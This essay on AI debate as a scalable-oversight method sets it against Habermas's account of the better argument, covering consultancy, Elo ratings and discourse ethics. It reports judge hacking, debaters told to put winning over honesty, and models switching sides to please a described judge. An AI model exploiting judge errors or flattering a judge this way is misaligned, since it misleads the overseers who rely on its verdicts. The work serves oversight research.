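# Persuasiveness and the Unforced Force of the Better Argument in the Judging of AI Debates

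## How AI debates are judged and where the question about persuasion arises

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two copies of a language model argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The method belongs to scalable oversight, a line of research on how to check AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people checking them. The name is also used for a different technique, in which several models discuss a question among themselves and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two because in judged debate the decision is made by a judge who takes no part in the argument.

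Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They began with a limit on ordinary training from human preferences, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they like. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves and can assess others that they cannot do, such as a robot's backflip, but some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but a person might be unable to judge those criticisms either, and the criticisms might have flaws of their own. In a debate, the systems keep criticising each other's claims until they reach something the judge can decide. Julian Michael, who later ran some of the main experiments, described the underlying problem in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* as supervising a system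 at a task that you cannot perform.

### The debate game

In an AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. To train a model, a developer would have it play against a copy of itself many times, as Go programs do. Users would then ask the trained model a question and take its opening answer without running a debate.

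Irving and colleagues illustrate how a debate unfolds with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the second statement would have overlooked the passport, and one who stopped after the third would not have known about the faster service. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters never list everything relevant to the choice. They follow a single line of argument, and if both debaters are strong, its outcome is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

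An example with prime numbers shows why a liar should lose a debate. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below a billion. She must also give a count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. Because her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge could not have counted some fifty million primes but can check whether this one number is prime.

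Irving and colleagues generalise the example with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited computing time who checks single answers can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same judge watches a debate with perfect play on both sides, the debaters can lead it to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe to be much larger and that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. They call this only an analogy. One reason is that the judge in the theorem is an algorithm, chosen to suit the problem, that makes no mistakes on the final step, so eloquence cannot sway it as it might sway a person reading arguments in English.

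For such judges, the proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy. They hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own), both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also say that experiments must determine whether the claim holds in any particular setting. Their own experiment was small and used images of handwritten digits.

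The claim compares a liar with the liar's opponent, so it depends on the two being roughly equal in strength. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play makes the debaters equally strong because the same network argues both sides. But a refutation only counts if the judge recognises it, and self-play does not ensure that. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion agrees with what one already thinks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early survey of such methods, restated the claim more loosely, saying that telling the truth is easier for the model than lying. It then raised the question of whether people could judge accurately when the debaters have "superior persuasion and deception ability."

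In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage because nobody has to lie and no player is assigned to fool the judge. In their own experiment, though, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, because an honest player who beats every liar shows that honesty is the best strategy. Most later experiments have also assigned sides, giving one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that some researchers have let debaters choose their side again, a format called "open debate". Below, "debater" means a model or person with an assigned answer unless otherwise stated.

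### Consultancy

If a judge answers 80% of questions correctly after reading debates, the debating may or may not be the reason. Comparing that judge with one who gets no help isn't enough to tell, because a judge with any informed adviser would probably do better than one without. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, therefore introduced a second comparison, called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for one of the two answers. The researchers assign that answer at random, so the consultant defends the correct one half the time, and the judge does not know when.

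Consultancy differs from debate mainly in that the adviser has no opponent, which makes it the natural test of whether opposition helps. In both conditions, the advisers can read a story that the judge cannot see, and the questions are about that story. This information gap stands in for the capability gap that motivated the proposal, in which debaters reason or argue better than the judge even when everyone has the same evidence. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's length limits for argument and quotation, so that a round of consultancy could hold as much text as a round of debate with two speakers.

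They also chose consultancy because it is a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training assistants on people's ratings. When raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful. A consultant assigned the wrong answer openly tries to make it sound true, which a badly trained assistant might do without being asked. But the consultant is wrong half the time, and a real assistant may well be right more often than that, so a debate that beats consultancy has beaten a less reliable adviser than many assistants would be.

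### Judge accuracy and persuasiveness

All of these experiments involve judge accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer, and persuasiveness, which is how often a debater wins the judge's verdict, whether or not its answer is true. The two can differ widely in consultancy. If a consultant always convinces the judge, its persuasiveness is as high as possible, but the judge's accuracy is 50% because half the assigned answers are wrong.

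Under the scoring rules that Michael and colleagues used, the judge's score depends on which answer is correct, while the debaters' scores depend only on the probabilities the judge gives at the end. The judge states a probability for each answer and scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct one, less 0.05 for each time the judge chose to prolong the debate. A debater scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability on their own answer. If the judge ends at 80% for the first debater's answer and 20% for the second's, the first debater scores −0.32 and the second −2.32, where higher is better, whichever answer is correct. Before the deduction for length, the judge scores −0.32 if the first answer is correct and −2.32 if the second is.

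Theoretical work has the same structure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first player's expected payoff as the probability that the judge decides in its favour, and the second player's as one minus that probability. These payoffs reward true answers only to the extent that the judge favours them, and they also reward players for exploiting any systematic error the judge makes. Researchers call this exploitation judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with a weaker AI model as the judge, predicts that judge hacking will be the default outcome of training with debate unless developers restrict the players.

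Irving and colleagues acknowledged in a section heading that training a superhuman AI "to be convincing" sounds dangerous. They argued that the obvious fixes would make matters worse. If both debaters were rewarded for honesty, someone would have to define honesty beforehand, and the two could collude on lies that sounded consistent. The design depends on each debater having a reason to expose the other.

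Another argument for rewarding persuasiveness is practical, since one can measure it without knowing the answer. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and people would want debate for questions that don't have one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, go further and advise against optimising for accuracy even where a key exists. Their models tended to concede when arguing for the wrong answer. If debaters always did this, the judge would be perfectly accurate, but the method would be useless because the debaters could not be relied on to concede correctly on questions whose answers nobody knows. So they selected for winning. In the version where the judge asks questions, they told the debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty."

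### Turning wins into ratings

To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. The researchers then chose the ratings whose predicted win rates were closest to the observed ones. They also gave each model two more ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the incorrect answer.

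These two ratings connect persuasiveness to accuracy. When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy defends the correct answer, and the judge is right exactly when that copy wins. That copy's predicted win rate is therefore the judge's predicted accuracy. If a model is 200 points stronger when it defends the correct answer, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316. One divided by 1.316 is 0.76, so the judge picks the correct answer about 76% of the time. With a difference of 0 points, the formula gives one half, so the judge is right half the time. With a difference of 400 points, the judge would be right 91% of the time. If the model were 200 points stronger when defending the incorrect answer, the judge would be right only 24% of the time and would do better by ignoring the debate.

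In the formula, judge accuracy depends only on the difference between the model's rating when it argues the correct side and its rating when it argues the incorrect side. If both ratings rise by 300 points, the model will beat many more rivals, but judge accuracy in the model's debates with itself will stay at 76%. Greater persuasiveness therefore improves judge accuracy only if it helps the correct side more than the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues found that it did so in their experiments, but the formula doesn't require this.

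A rating also doesn't show how a debater won. A 200-point gap might come from better evidence, or from the model arguing poorly when it has to defend something false. Length can also raise a rating. Khan and colleagues capped the number of words after seeing that their AI judge preferred longer arguments. Ratings also depend on who is judging, and the same researchers found signs that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

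### The question

Jürgen Habermas (1929 to March 2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist in the Frankfurt School's tradition of critical theory and, as Pensky (2026) recounts in *Jürgen Habermas*, a public intellectual for nearly 75 years. He held that in genuine discourse only the "unforced force" of the better argument should move the participants, and he set conditions on discourse to keep other influences out. In an AI debate, the judge is supposed to respond to the better argument, but the two debaters gain from anything the judge responds to, so a confident tone earns the same reward as a sound inference if it shifts the verdict by the same amount.

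Whether this is a serious defect depends on what shifts verdicts. The debaters may know more than the judge, reason better, or have rhetorical skill that would serve either answer equally well. The judge may also have biases that a debater can use, knowingly or not. Any of these might amount to hidden coercion, meaning influence that gives the judge no reason and that the judge doesn't notice, or might be an ordinary part of learning from someone better informed. Judge accuracy is only indirect evidence of which it is. A judge can reach the correct answer because the honest debater wrote more fluently, and can reach the wrong one after carefully weighing the best arguments either side offered.

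## What Habermas meant by the unforced force of the better argument

The German phrase is *der zwanglose Zwang des besseren Arguments*. *Zwang* means compulsion and *zwanglos* means free of compulsion, so the paradox is deliberate. Habermas used versions of the phrase for almost fifty years. In *Legitimation Crisis* (Habermas, 1976), first published in German in 1973, he described a kind of discussion in which "no force except that of the better argument is exercised." In *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998), he wrote that a well-structured discussion can ensure that the "unforced force of the better argument alone" decides whether the participants say yes or no. The phrase also appears in *Once again* (Habermas, 2021), the English text of a lecture he gave the day after his ninetieth birthday.

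The compulsion is real in that a person who understands an argument and can find nothing wrong with it cannot simply choose to be unconvinced. But the argument works only through that person's own judgement. In the 2019 lecture, which deals with moral reasons, Habermas said that reasons both constrain rational beings and lead them to take a stance of their own.

Following the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Stephen Toulmin, Habermas used "argument" to mean "substantial arguments", the explanations and justifications that give people grounds for accepting a claim they had doubted, rather than logical proofs. A valid deduction only draws out what its premises already contain, so it cannot settle a dispute about the premises. There is no formal test for which of two substantial arguments is better, and people can disagree even about what makes an argument good.

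In his 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"), Habermas looked at how a discussion proceeds to distinguish a genuine consensus from a false one. Thomas McCarthy, the translator of Habermas's *Legitimation Crisis*, explains the difficulty in his introduction to that book. Any criterion for telling the two apart needs a justification. Justifying it by discussion would be circular, and justifying it any other way would give up the idea that discussion settles such matters. Habermas tried to avoid both problems by describing the force of the better argument entirely through the form of the discussion. He therefore wrote much more about who may speak, and under what conditions, than about what makes an argument good.

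### What a speaker vouches for

Habermas used the term "validity claims" for what a speaker implicitly vouches for. Maeve Cooke's introduction to Habermas's *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998), a collection of his essays on language, lists three. A speaker claims that what they say or take for granted is true, that it is right for them to say it in the circumstances, and that they are sincere. In earlier work, Habermas counted intelligibility as a fourth.

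One of his examples is a professor who asks a seminar participant to fetch a glass of water. The participant could object that the nearest tap is too far away to get back before the session ends, so the request rests on a false assumption. They could object that a professor has no business treating participants like employees, so the request isn't right. Or they could object that the professor really wants to embarrass them in front of the others, so the request isn't sincere. A speaker claims truth, rightness and sincerity with every serious utterance, but usually makes only one of these claims explicit.

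A speaker who makes these claims takes on an obligation to give reasons if asked. Usually nobody asks. When a hearer does object, the participants can break off the conversation, try to get their way by other means, or examine the disputed claim together. Habermas called this joint examination "discourse." In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1984), he compared argument to a "court of appeal" for disagreements that everyday routines can no longer head off and that people do not want to settle by force.

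### One claim, accepted in four ways

Suppose a mechanic correctly tells a customer that her brake pads need replacing. In each version of the story, she agrees.

In the first version, the mechanic takes off a wheel, measures the brake pad at two millimetres and shows her that the manufacturer's minimum is three. She can read the gauge herself, ask whether that minimum applies to her model, and decline the work. In the second, he keeps her keys until she authorises the work. In the third, he offers to cancel an unpaid bill if she agrees to the work. In the fourth, he shows her a badly worn pad that came from another car.

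The threat and the offer do give her reasons to say yes, such as getting her keys back, but those reasons have no bearing on whether the pads are worn. Habermas drew this distinction when he separated agreement based on "epistemic reasons", which bear on whether a claim is valid, from a contract that each party accepts for its own advantage. The trick with the other car's pad, unlike the threat, imitates the better argument, because it leads the customer to believe mistakenly that she has an epistemic reason to agree.

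The four agreements also differ in how long they last. In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas argued that if people follow a norm only out of inclination, interest or fear of sanctions, it is hard to see why they should feel bound by it once those motives change. He was writing about social norms, but the same point applies in the garage example. Once the customer has her keys, the threat no longer gives her a reason to accept the claim about the pads, but the measurement still does.

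If the pads had been sound, the measurement would have shown it, but the withheld keys, the cancelled bill and the borrowed pad would have worked just as well. Judge accuracy, as the debate experiments measure it, does not capture this difference, because it would count all four customers as correct.

### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas placed these differences in a general theory of action. People act strategically when they try to get a result by influencing other people's decisions. They act communicatively when they coordinate their plans by reaching an understanding that each could accept for reasons. They still have their own goals, but pursue them only if they can agree about the situation they are in.

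Strategic action need not be dishonest or even unfriendly. Two people haggling over a house each know what the other is doing, and so do two chess players. A threat is also open strategic action. Habermas objected on conceptual grounds to passing off its result as agreement. In the central chapter of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, which the 1998 collection reprints, he argued that neither party can impose an agreement on the other. A person can be forced to say "I agree", but someone who says it under duress does not regard the outcome as an agreement.

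Habermas meant communicative and strategic action as two types of conduct that differ in the participants' attitude, not as two ways of describing the same conduct. He thought competent speakers can usually tell whether they are influencing someone or coming to an understanding with them. He accepted that real conversations are less tidy. For instance, people who do not yet share enough background to say directly what they mean may begin by dropping hints. He regarded such moves as harmless if the conversation as a whole still aims at understanding.

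### Aims that the speaker cannot declare

Habermas used a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin to explain why some influence works only while the hearer is unaware of it. Austin called asserting, warning and promising illocutionary acts, because a speaker does them *in* saying something. The speaker may also frighten, reassure or embarrass the hearer *by* saying it, which Austin called a perlocutionary act. In one of Habermas's examples, a woman tells someone that she has given notice at her firm. Her assertion succeeds once the hearer understands it and accepts it as true. Whether it also frightens or relieves the hearer depends on the circumstances.

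Habermas combined this with a criterion from another Oxford philosopher, P. F. Strawson. A speaker can achieve an illocutionary aim only by making it plain, as in "I hereby warn you", because a warning that nobody recognises as a warning has failed. A perlocutionary aim, on this account, fails if the speaker admits to it, so nobody can mislead a listener by saying "I hereby mislead you".

In another of Habermas's examples, a host tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure. The guest has agreed only to listen to a story, and the host uses that agreement for a purpose the guest has had no chance to accept or refuse. If the host announced the purpose, the guest would have to decide whether to stay, and might well leave.

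The host also needs the guest to follow the story, or it would not keep him there. Habermas concluded from cases like this that the manipulative use of language is parasitic on its ordinary use, because nobody could mislead a hearer who never took what people said at face value.

Strawson's criterion is too strong as a claim about all perlocutionary effects. A friend can announce that she is going to cheer someone up and still do it, and a barrister can tell a jury that she hopes to persuade them. Habermas narrowed the claim in later essays, accepting that only some of these effects depend on concealment. For those that do, his account suggests testing whether the influence would survive if the speaker explained it. The mechanic could explain why he is measuring the pad and still be persuasive, but not why he is holding up a pad from another car.

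An observer would have to apply this test to each device separately, because people can declare their aims openly and still use hidden means. Every customer knows that a garage wants to sell repairs, for example, but the garage can still hide how it persuades her to buy them. An influence can also pass the test without being reasonable. A threat passes easily because it works only if the hearer knows about it, but it gives the customer no evidence about the condition of her brakes.

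### Manipulation and systematically distorted communication

Habermas divided concealed strategic action into two kinds, according to whether the speaker knows that she is acting strategically. In manipulation, at least one participant pursues a result while letting the others believe that everyone is trying to reach an understanding. In what he called systematically distorted communication, at least one participant also deceives herself. She believes that she is trying to reach an understanding but only keeps up the appearance. Habermas connected this self-deception with the defence mechanisms of psychoanalysis, in which people deal with conflicts unconsciously, and thought that it disturbs a person's relation to herself as well as to others.

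The mechanic with the borrowed pad is a manipulator. Suppose instead that the garage pays its mechanics a commission, and after some years one of them starts to mistake good pads for worn ones. He recommends unnecessary replacements and believes he does so for the customers' safety. If a customer asks whether the commission affects his advice, he will sincerely deny it. Questioning him would not expose the problem, because he is not hiding anything he knows.

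Habermas thought that ideologies have a similar effect on whole societies. In *Legitimation Crisis*, he wrote that an ideology both justifies a system of norms and keeps people from examining the justification, by limiting communication in ways that are hard to notice. On this view, influence can be coercive even if nobody intends it to be and everyone involved would describe the exchange as free.

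Distortion is therefore harder to prove than manipulation. A dishonest mechanic may keep the other car's pad in a drawer, where an inspector could find it. To prove that the self-deceived mechanic's judgment was distorted, an inspector would need to know what the mechanic would have recommended without the commission. Habermas proposed a similar comparison for societies, between existing norms and the norms people would have adopted if they could have discussed them freely. But nobody can observe that discussion, so the critic has to reconstruct its outcome and may get it wrong.

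### The rules of discourse

Habermas set out the conditions of discourse several times. In "Discourse Ethics", an essay in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he adopted a list of rules from Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher. Some of the rules are logical. Speakers must not contradict themselves, must treat cases alike if they are alike in all relevant respects, and must not use the same expression in different senses. Others concern the conduct of the exchange. Speakers may assert only what they really believe, and anyone who disputes something that is not under discussion must give a reason for bringing it up. The remaining rules are the ones closest to the idea of unforced force:

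1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may prevent a speaker from using these rights.

In the 1998 text, Habermas named four presuppositions as the most important. Each closely resembles one of Alexy's rules, and the mechanic could violate any of them.

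| Presupposition in 1998 | Nearest rule from Alexy | A breach at the garage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be shut out | Everyone able to speak and act may take part | The mechanic will not let the customer ring another garage |
| All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute | Everyone may question or introduce any assertion | He talks without a pause and takes no questions |
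| Participants mean what they say | Speakers assert only what they believe | He presents another car's pad as hers |
| Only the better reasons, and no external or internal coercion, motivate a yes or no | No coercion may prevent speakers from using their rights | He keeps her keys |

Alexy's version of the condition on coercion protects people's right to speak. The 1998 version also protects their response to what others say, by requiring that only the better reasons motivate it. The later wording matters more to someone who mainly listens, such as the judge of a debate.

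### What has to be equal

In all these versions, the participants must have equal opportunities. McCarthy's summary of the early theory, in his introduction to Habermas's *Legitimation Crisis*, gives the most detail on these requirements, which are called the symmetry conditions. All participants must have the same chance to begin a discussion and keep it going, and to put forward, question and give reasons for or against statements, explanations and interpretations. They must also be equally free to express their feelings and intentions, and equally entitled to command, oppose, permit and forbid.

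None of these conditions requires people to be equally clever, well informed or eloquent. Alexy's rule on taking part requires only that they be able to speak and act, and doesn't compare their abilities beyond that. If Habermas had required equal abilities, hardly any actual discussion would have met his conditions even approximately, and people could not have learned from experts by discussing things with them. A mechanic who knows far more about brakes than his customer has not breached any of the conditions so far.

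But opportunities can depend on abilities. McCarthy writes of an "effective equality of chances", which suggests more than formal permission. The customer may be free to question any statement the mechanic makes without knowing which to question. If a chance to object includes some prospect of recognising what to object to, a large enough gap in knowledge will also reduce her opportunities. Habermas did not specify how much understanding a real opportunity requires, so his conditions do not settle when a difference in ability becomes a difference in opportunity.

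He did become clearer about how far the demand for freedom from coercion extends. In the early version, the equal right to command and forbid concerned people's relations in general, and McCarthy concludes that the conditions of ideal discourse are connected with an ideal form of life. By 1998, Habermas held that the absence of coercion "refers to the process of argumentation itself" and not to relations between people outside it. The mechanic may be much richer than his customer, or be her landlord, but on the later view this matters only if it affects what she dares to say or what she accepts.

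### From an ideal situation to unavoidable assumptions

In the early 1970s, Habermas called a discussion that meets all these conditions an "ideal speech situation". He came to regret the term, which suggests a state that people might one day reach, or a blueprint for a perfect society. In Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas's *Kommunikative Vernunft* (2016), a published interview, he called the term thoroughly misleading because it made a thing out of what he had meant as a set of assumptions.

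The assumptions were already in Habermas's early theory. A passage McCarthy quotes describes the ideal speech situation as "a reciprocal supposition" that people cannot avoid making when they enter a discourse. Habermas later made this idea central. When people argue seriously, they have to assume that the better argument will count, even if they know that this is never wholly true. Otherwise they would have no reason to offer one another arguments, and would bargain or give orders instead.

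"Discourse Ethics" makes a linguistic argument for this. We can say that we convinced someone with good reasons, but it sounds wrong to say that we convinced someone with lies. We would more naturally say that we talked the person into believing something. The word "convince" already implies that reasons changed the person's mind, so someone who claims to have convinced others but admits to having silenced or deceived them undermines their own claim.

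Habermas also changed his mind about what successful discourse would show. In his early theory, calling a statement true meant saying that people could reach a justified consensus on it whenever and wherever they entered into a discourse about it. By 1998 he had given up this view, writing that a statement may turn out to be false however well people have justified it. A fair discussion gives its participants good grounds for accepting a result, and they must stay ready to defend it against later objections. He made an exception for moral norms, whose validity depends partly on the agreement itself, but this exception does not cover the debate experiments, because their questions are mostly about facts.

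### The ideal as a yardstick

Habermas still thought that the ideal could serve as a standard for criticism. In the interview with Krüger and colleagues, he explained that a critic can confront a practice with its participants' own assumptions. In his example, people would not vote in an election unless they assumed that every vote counts, so a critic who shows that some votes do not count is holding the election to the voters' own standard. This kind of criticism applies only where participants make the relevant assumptions. Two people haggling over a house have not claimed to be looking for its true value, so it would be odd to criticize them for failing to find it.

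Every actual discussion falls short of the ideal, so pointing out that one does proves little by itself. McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's *Legitimation Crisis*, writes that people can approximate the conditions more or less closely but can never establish with certainty that they hold. To make a useful criticism, someone therefore has to say which condition failed and give some reason to think the failure affected the result. Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can separate argument from power and rhetoric at all.

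Habermas also did not rank the four presuppositions or say how much of one could make up for a lack of another. Suppose everyone in one meeting speaks for the same time but several people lie, while everyone in another is honest but two experts do nearly all the talking. His account does not determine which meeting is closer to the ideal. He was not trying to measure how close discussions come to it. In the essay on strategic and communicative action, he said he was analysing what competent speakers already know about reaching an understanding, not empirically describing psychological dispositions.

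Comparisons are more promising than absolute scores. An experimenter could have two mechanics show customers the same gauge reading, one speaking confidently and the other hesitantly. If more customers agreed with the confident mechanic, something other than the measurement must have influenced some of them. Calling this coercion would require a further argument, because a mechanic's confidence can be evidence that he knows his trade.

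## Whether a contest with assigned sides can meet Habermas's conditions

Suppose two copies of a language model have read a story about a shipwreck, and a judge who has not read it must decide whether the captain knew the hull was leaking. The researchers assign one copy to argue "yes" and the other to argue "no". Even if the copies argue equally well and the judge has no biases, the exchange differs from the discussions Habermas had in mind, because both copies defend answers they did not choose and gain only from the verdict.

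### The four presuppositions in a debate

Competition does not disqualify a debate. Feteris (2003), in *The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory*, explains that Habermas described argument, at the level of procedure, as a search for truth "organized in the form of a competition." Proponents and opponents step back from the pressure to act and treat the disputed claim as a hypothesis. But he put the rule of sincerity at the same level, so competitors may assert only what they believe.

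In the shipwreck debate, at least one copy breaks that rule. The copies are the same model, so if the model has a belief about the captain, both copies presumably share it, and one of them has to argue against it. The other is sincere only by luck, because it would have argued the opposite if the researchers had swapped the sides.

However, the judge knows the sides were assigned, so the debaters are acting strategically but openly, without manipulating anyone. The debater for "no" would be manipulating the judge if they invented a passage in which the first mate hides the leak from the captain, because the invention works only if the judge believes it is part of the story.

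Habermas also required that nobody with something relevant to say be shut out. A debate admits only two speakers and two answers, so a reader who thinks the captain suspected a leak without knowing of one cannot take part. This does little harm in most experiments, because the researchers know that one of the two answers is correct and that a debater will defend it. On a question nobody has answered yet, both answers may be wrong. Self-play narrows the discussion further, since neither copy of the model can raise a consideration that the model has never learned.

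Of Habermas's presuppositions, debates come closest to meeting equal opportunity to contribute, at least between the debaters. Unlike speakers in most conversations, they have the same number of turns and the same word limit, but speaking order can still give one of them an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four models debated one another in front of a model judge. When the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest statement before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker by a statistically significant margin in five of the six pairings. This result does not show whether speaking order sways human judges. The second speaker gets one more chance to rebut and has the last word, and the experiment does not separate the two advantages. Many experiments avoid both by having the debaters write each round simultaneously.

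The debaters and the judge are not equals. Only the judge decides the outcome, but judges usually cannot propose a third answer or a theory of their own for the debaters to criticise, though in some versions they can ask questions. In the discussions Habermas described, every participant both makes claims and accepts or rejects the claims of others, whereas a debate divides these activities between different participants.

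This division matters most for the last presupposition, that only the better reasons motivate a yes or no. Even if the debater for "no" finds an entry about the leak in the captain's own log, they will keep saying "no", because conceding would mean losing. Since no argument can change a debater's official position, this presupposition could hold only for the judge.

### The courtroom

Trials break most of the same rules, yet few people conclude that they are irrational. A defence lawyer takes a side before hearing the evidence in court, wants to win, and does not switch sides when the prosecution makes a good point. Carro and colleagues compare AI debates to trials because in both, opposing parties address someone who was not present at the events in dispute.

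In a 1971 exchange with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Habermas held that a legal process is a form of strategic action, which does not aim at rational consensus. By 1981, when *The Theory of Communicative Action* appeared in German, he was treating legal proceedings as communicative action. Feteris (1999), in *Habermas' Theory of Communicative Rationality*, attributes the change to Robert Alexy, whose rules of discourse Habermas also adopted. Alexy had objected that a legal process is a specific form of rational discussion, despite its restrictions.

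Alexy called legal argument a "special case" of the more general kind of argument about what people ought to do. Habermas rejected this part of Alexy's theory in *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, because a legal decision has to fit the existing law and procedures of a particular community, while moral argument does not. He treated legal and moral argument as separate forms of rational discourse, both governed by the same general principle. Both men still thought that argument in court could be rational even though the parties want to win, which is the point that matters for AI debate.

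Habermas could hold this view because he looked at the institution as well as the speakers. According to Feteris, he thought that codes of procedure set the bounds within which the parties may deal with the law strategically. He also explained that a society would want such an institution because free discussion may reach the wrong result, an ambiguous one, or none in time. Courts have to decide, so the law restricts argument by tying it to existing law, limiting its subjects, setting the burden of proof, assigning roles, and imposing deadlines. AI debate has no equivalent of existing law, but it does fix the question, the roles and the length.

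In an ordinary discussion, sincere speakers give hearers some reason to rely on what they say, and they raise objections they actually hold. The case for partisan speakers depends on opposition providing some of the same benefits, as it can in a trial. The prosecution looks for evidence of guilt and the defence for evidence of innocence, so each has a reason to find what the other would leave out. An honest investigator working alone may settle on a theory early and stop looking. The judge has nothing to gain from either result and can compare what the two sides found, so nobody has to be both fully informed and impartial.

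For a contest with assigned sides to meet Habermas's conditions, the parties must be about equally able to find and present evidence, and the judge must be able to follow them. A defendant whose lawyer sleeps through the trial, for example, does not get a real hearing. There must also be limits on what the parties may do to win. In AI debate, self-play does much to make the debaters equal, and experiments can test how well judges follow them. AI debate differs most from a court in its limits on conduct.

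### What courts have that debates lack

According to Feteris, Habermas considers court proceedings impartial because the judge is a neutral arbiter, hears both sides, follows rules about the burden of proof, and has to justify the decision. AI debate guarantees that the judge hears both sides, which consultancy does not. The judge also has no stake in either answer, and Michael and colleagues went further by scoring their judges on accuracy. But a typical debate has no rules about the burden of proof, and the judge doesn't have to justify the decision.

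The burden of proof affects how honest a partisan can be. A lawyer whose client is probably guilty can sincerely tell the court that the prosecution has not proved its case, without having to claim that the client is innocent. The debater assigned "no" in the shipwreck debate can point out weaknesses in the other side's evidence, but the judge is choosing between two answers, and "not proved" isn't one of them. A false assignment therefore puts more pressure on a debater to assert something false than a weak case puts on a lawyer.

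Lawyers also have duties of candour. In the United States, for example, professional rules forbid them to knowingly make false statements to a court or to offer evidence they know to be false. Khan and colleagues told their debaters in one version that winning came before absolute honesty. An AI debate relies mainly on the opponent to expose lies, but the opponent may miss one or run out of words before dealing with it. The debaters are also often the judge's only source of information, so they serve as unsworn witnesses as well as advocates.

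Courts can also correct mistakes. When a judge publishes reasons, the parties and the public can examine them, and a higher court can overturn a decision that rests on a bad one. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge only has to name a winner, so nobody may learn that "no" won because its debater used nautical terms with confidence. Researchers can ask judges to explain their decisions, but a poor explanation won't reduce the winner's reward unless the game is designed that way.

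A debate's verdict is not acceptable merely because everyone kept to the rules. Habermas made a similar point about law. The sociologist Max Weber thought that modern law could legitimate political power through its formal properties alone, such as general rules and strict procedures. Habermas (1986), in *Law and Morality*, replied that these properties confer legitimacy only in the light of moral principles, and that legal procedures matter because they give moral argument an institutional form. Similarly, anyone who defends a verdict by appeal to the debate's rules, such as equal word limits, has to show that those rules help the judge respond to arguments.

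Developers could add some of the missing safeguards while keeping assigned sides. They could penalise invented quotations, let the judge answer "not proved", or have a second judge review the first one's written reasons. These changes would make debate more like a trial, although a debater could still argue for an answer it does not believe.

### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Letting debaters choose their side would restore sincerity more directly. Carro and colleagues tested how models use that choice and whether arguing against a belief affects the result. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

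The researchers measured the beliefs of four models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model each question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145 questions.

Before a debate, a model read a description of the judge and said which side it preferred to defend. The researchers wrote each description so that the judge would seem to disagree with the model. For example, a model that put doing one's duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour. Without a description, they rarely departed from their measured beliefs.

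Letting the debaters choose their sides therefore did not make them sincere. The experiment gave instructions to finished models and did not train them to win, yet the prospect of persuading a particular judge was enough to change what they were willing to defend. The effect of having an opponent varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

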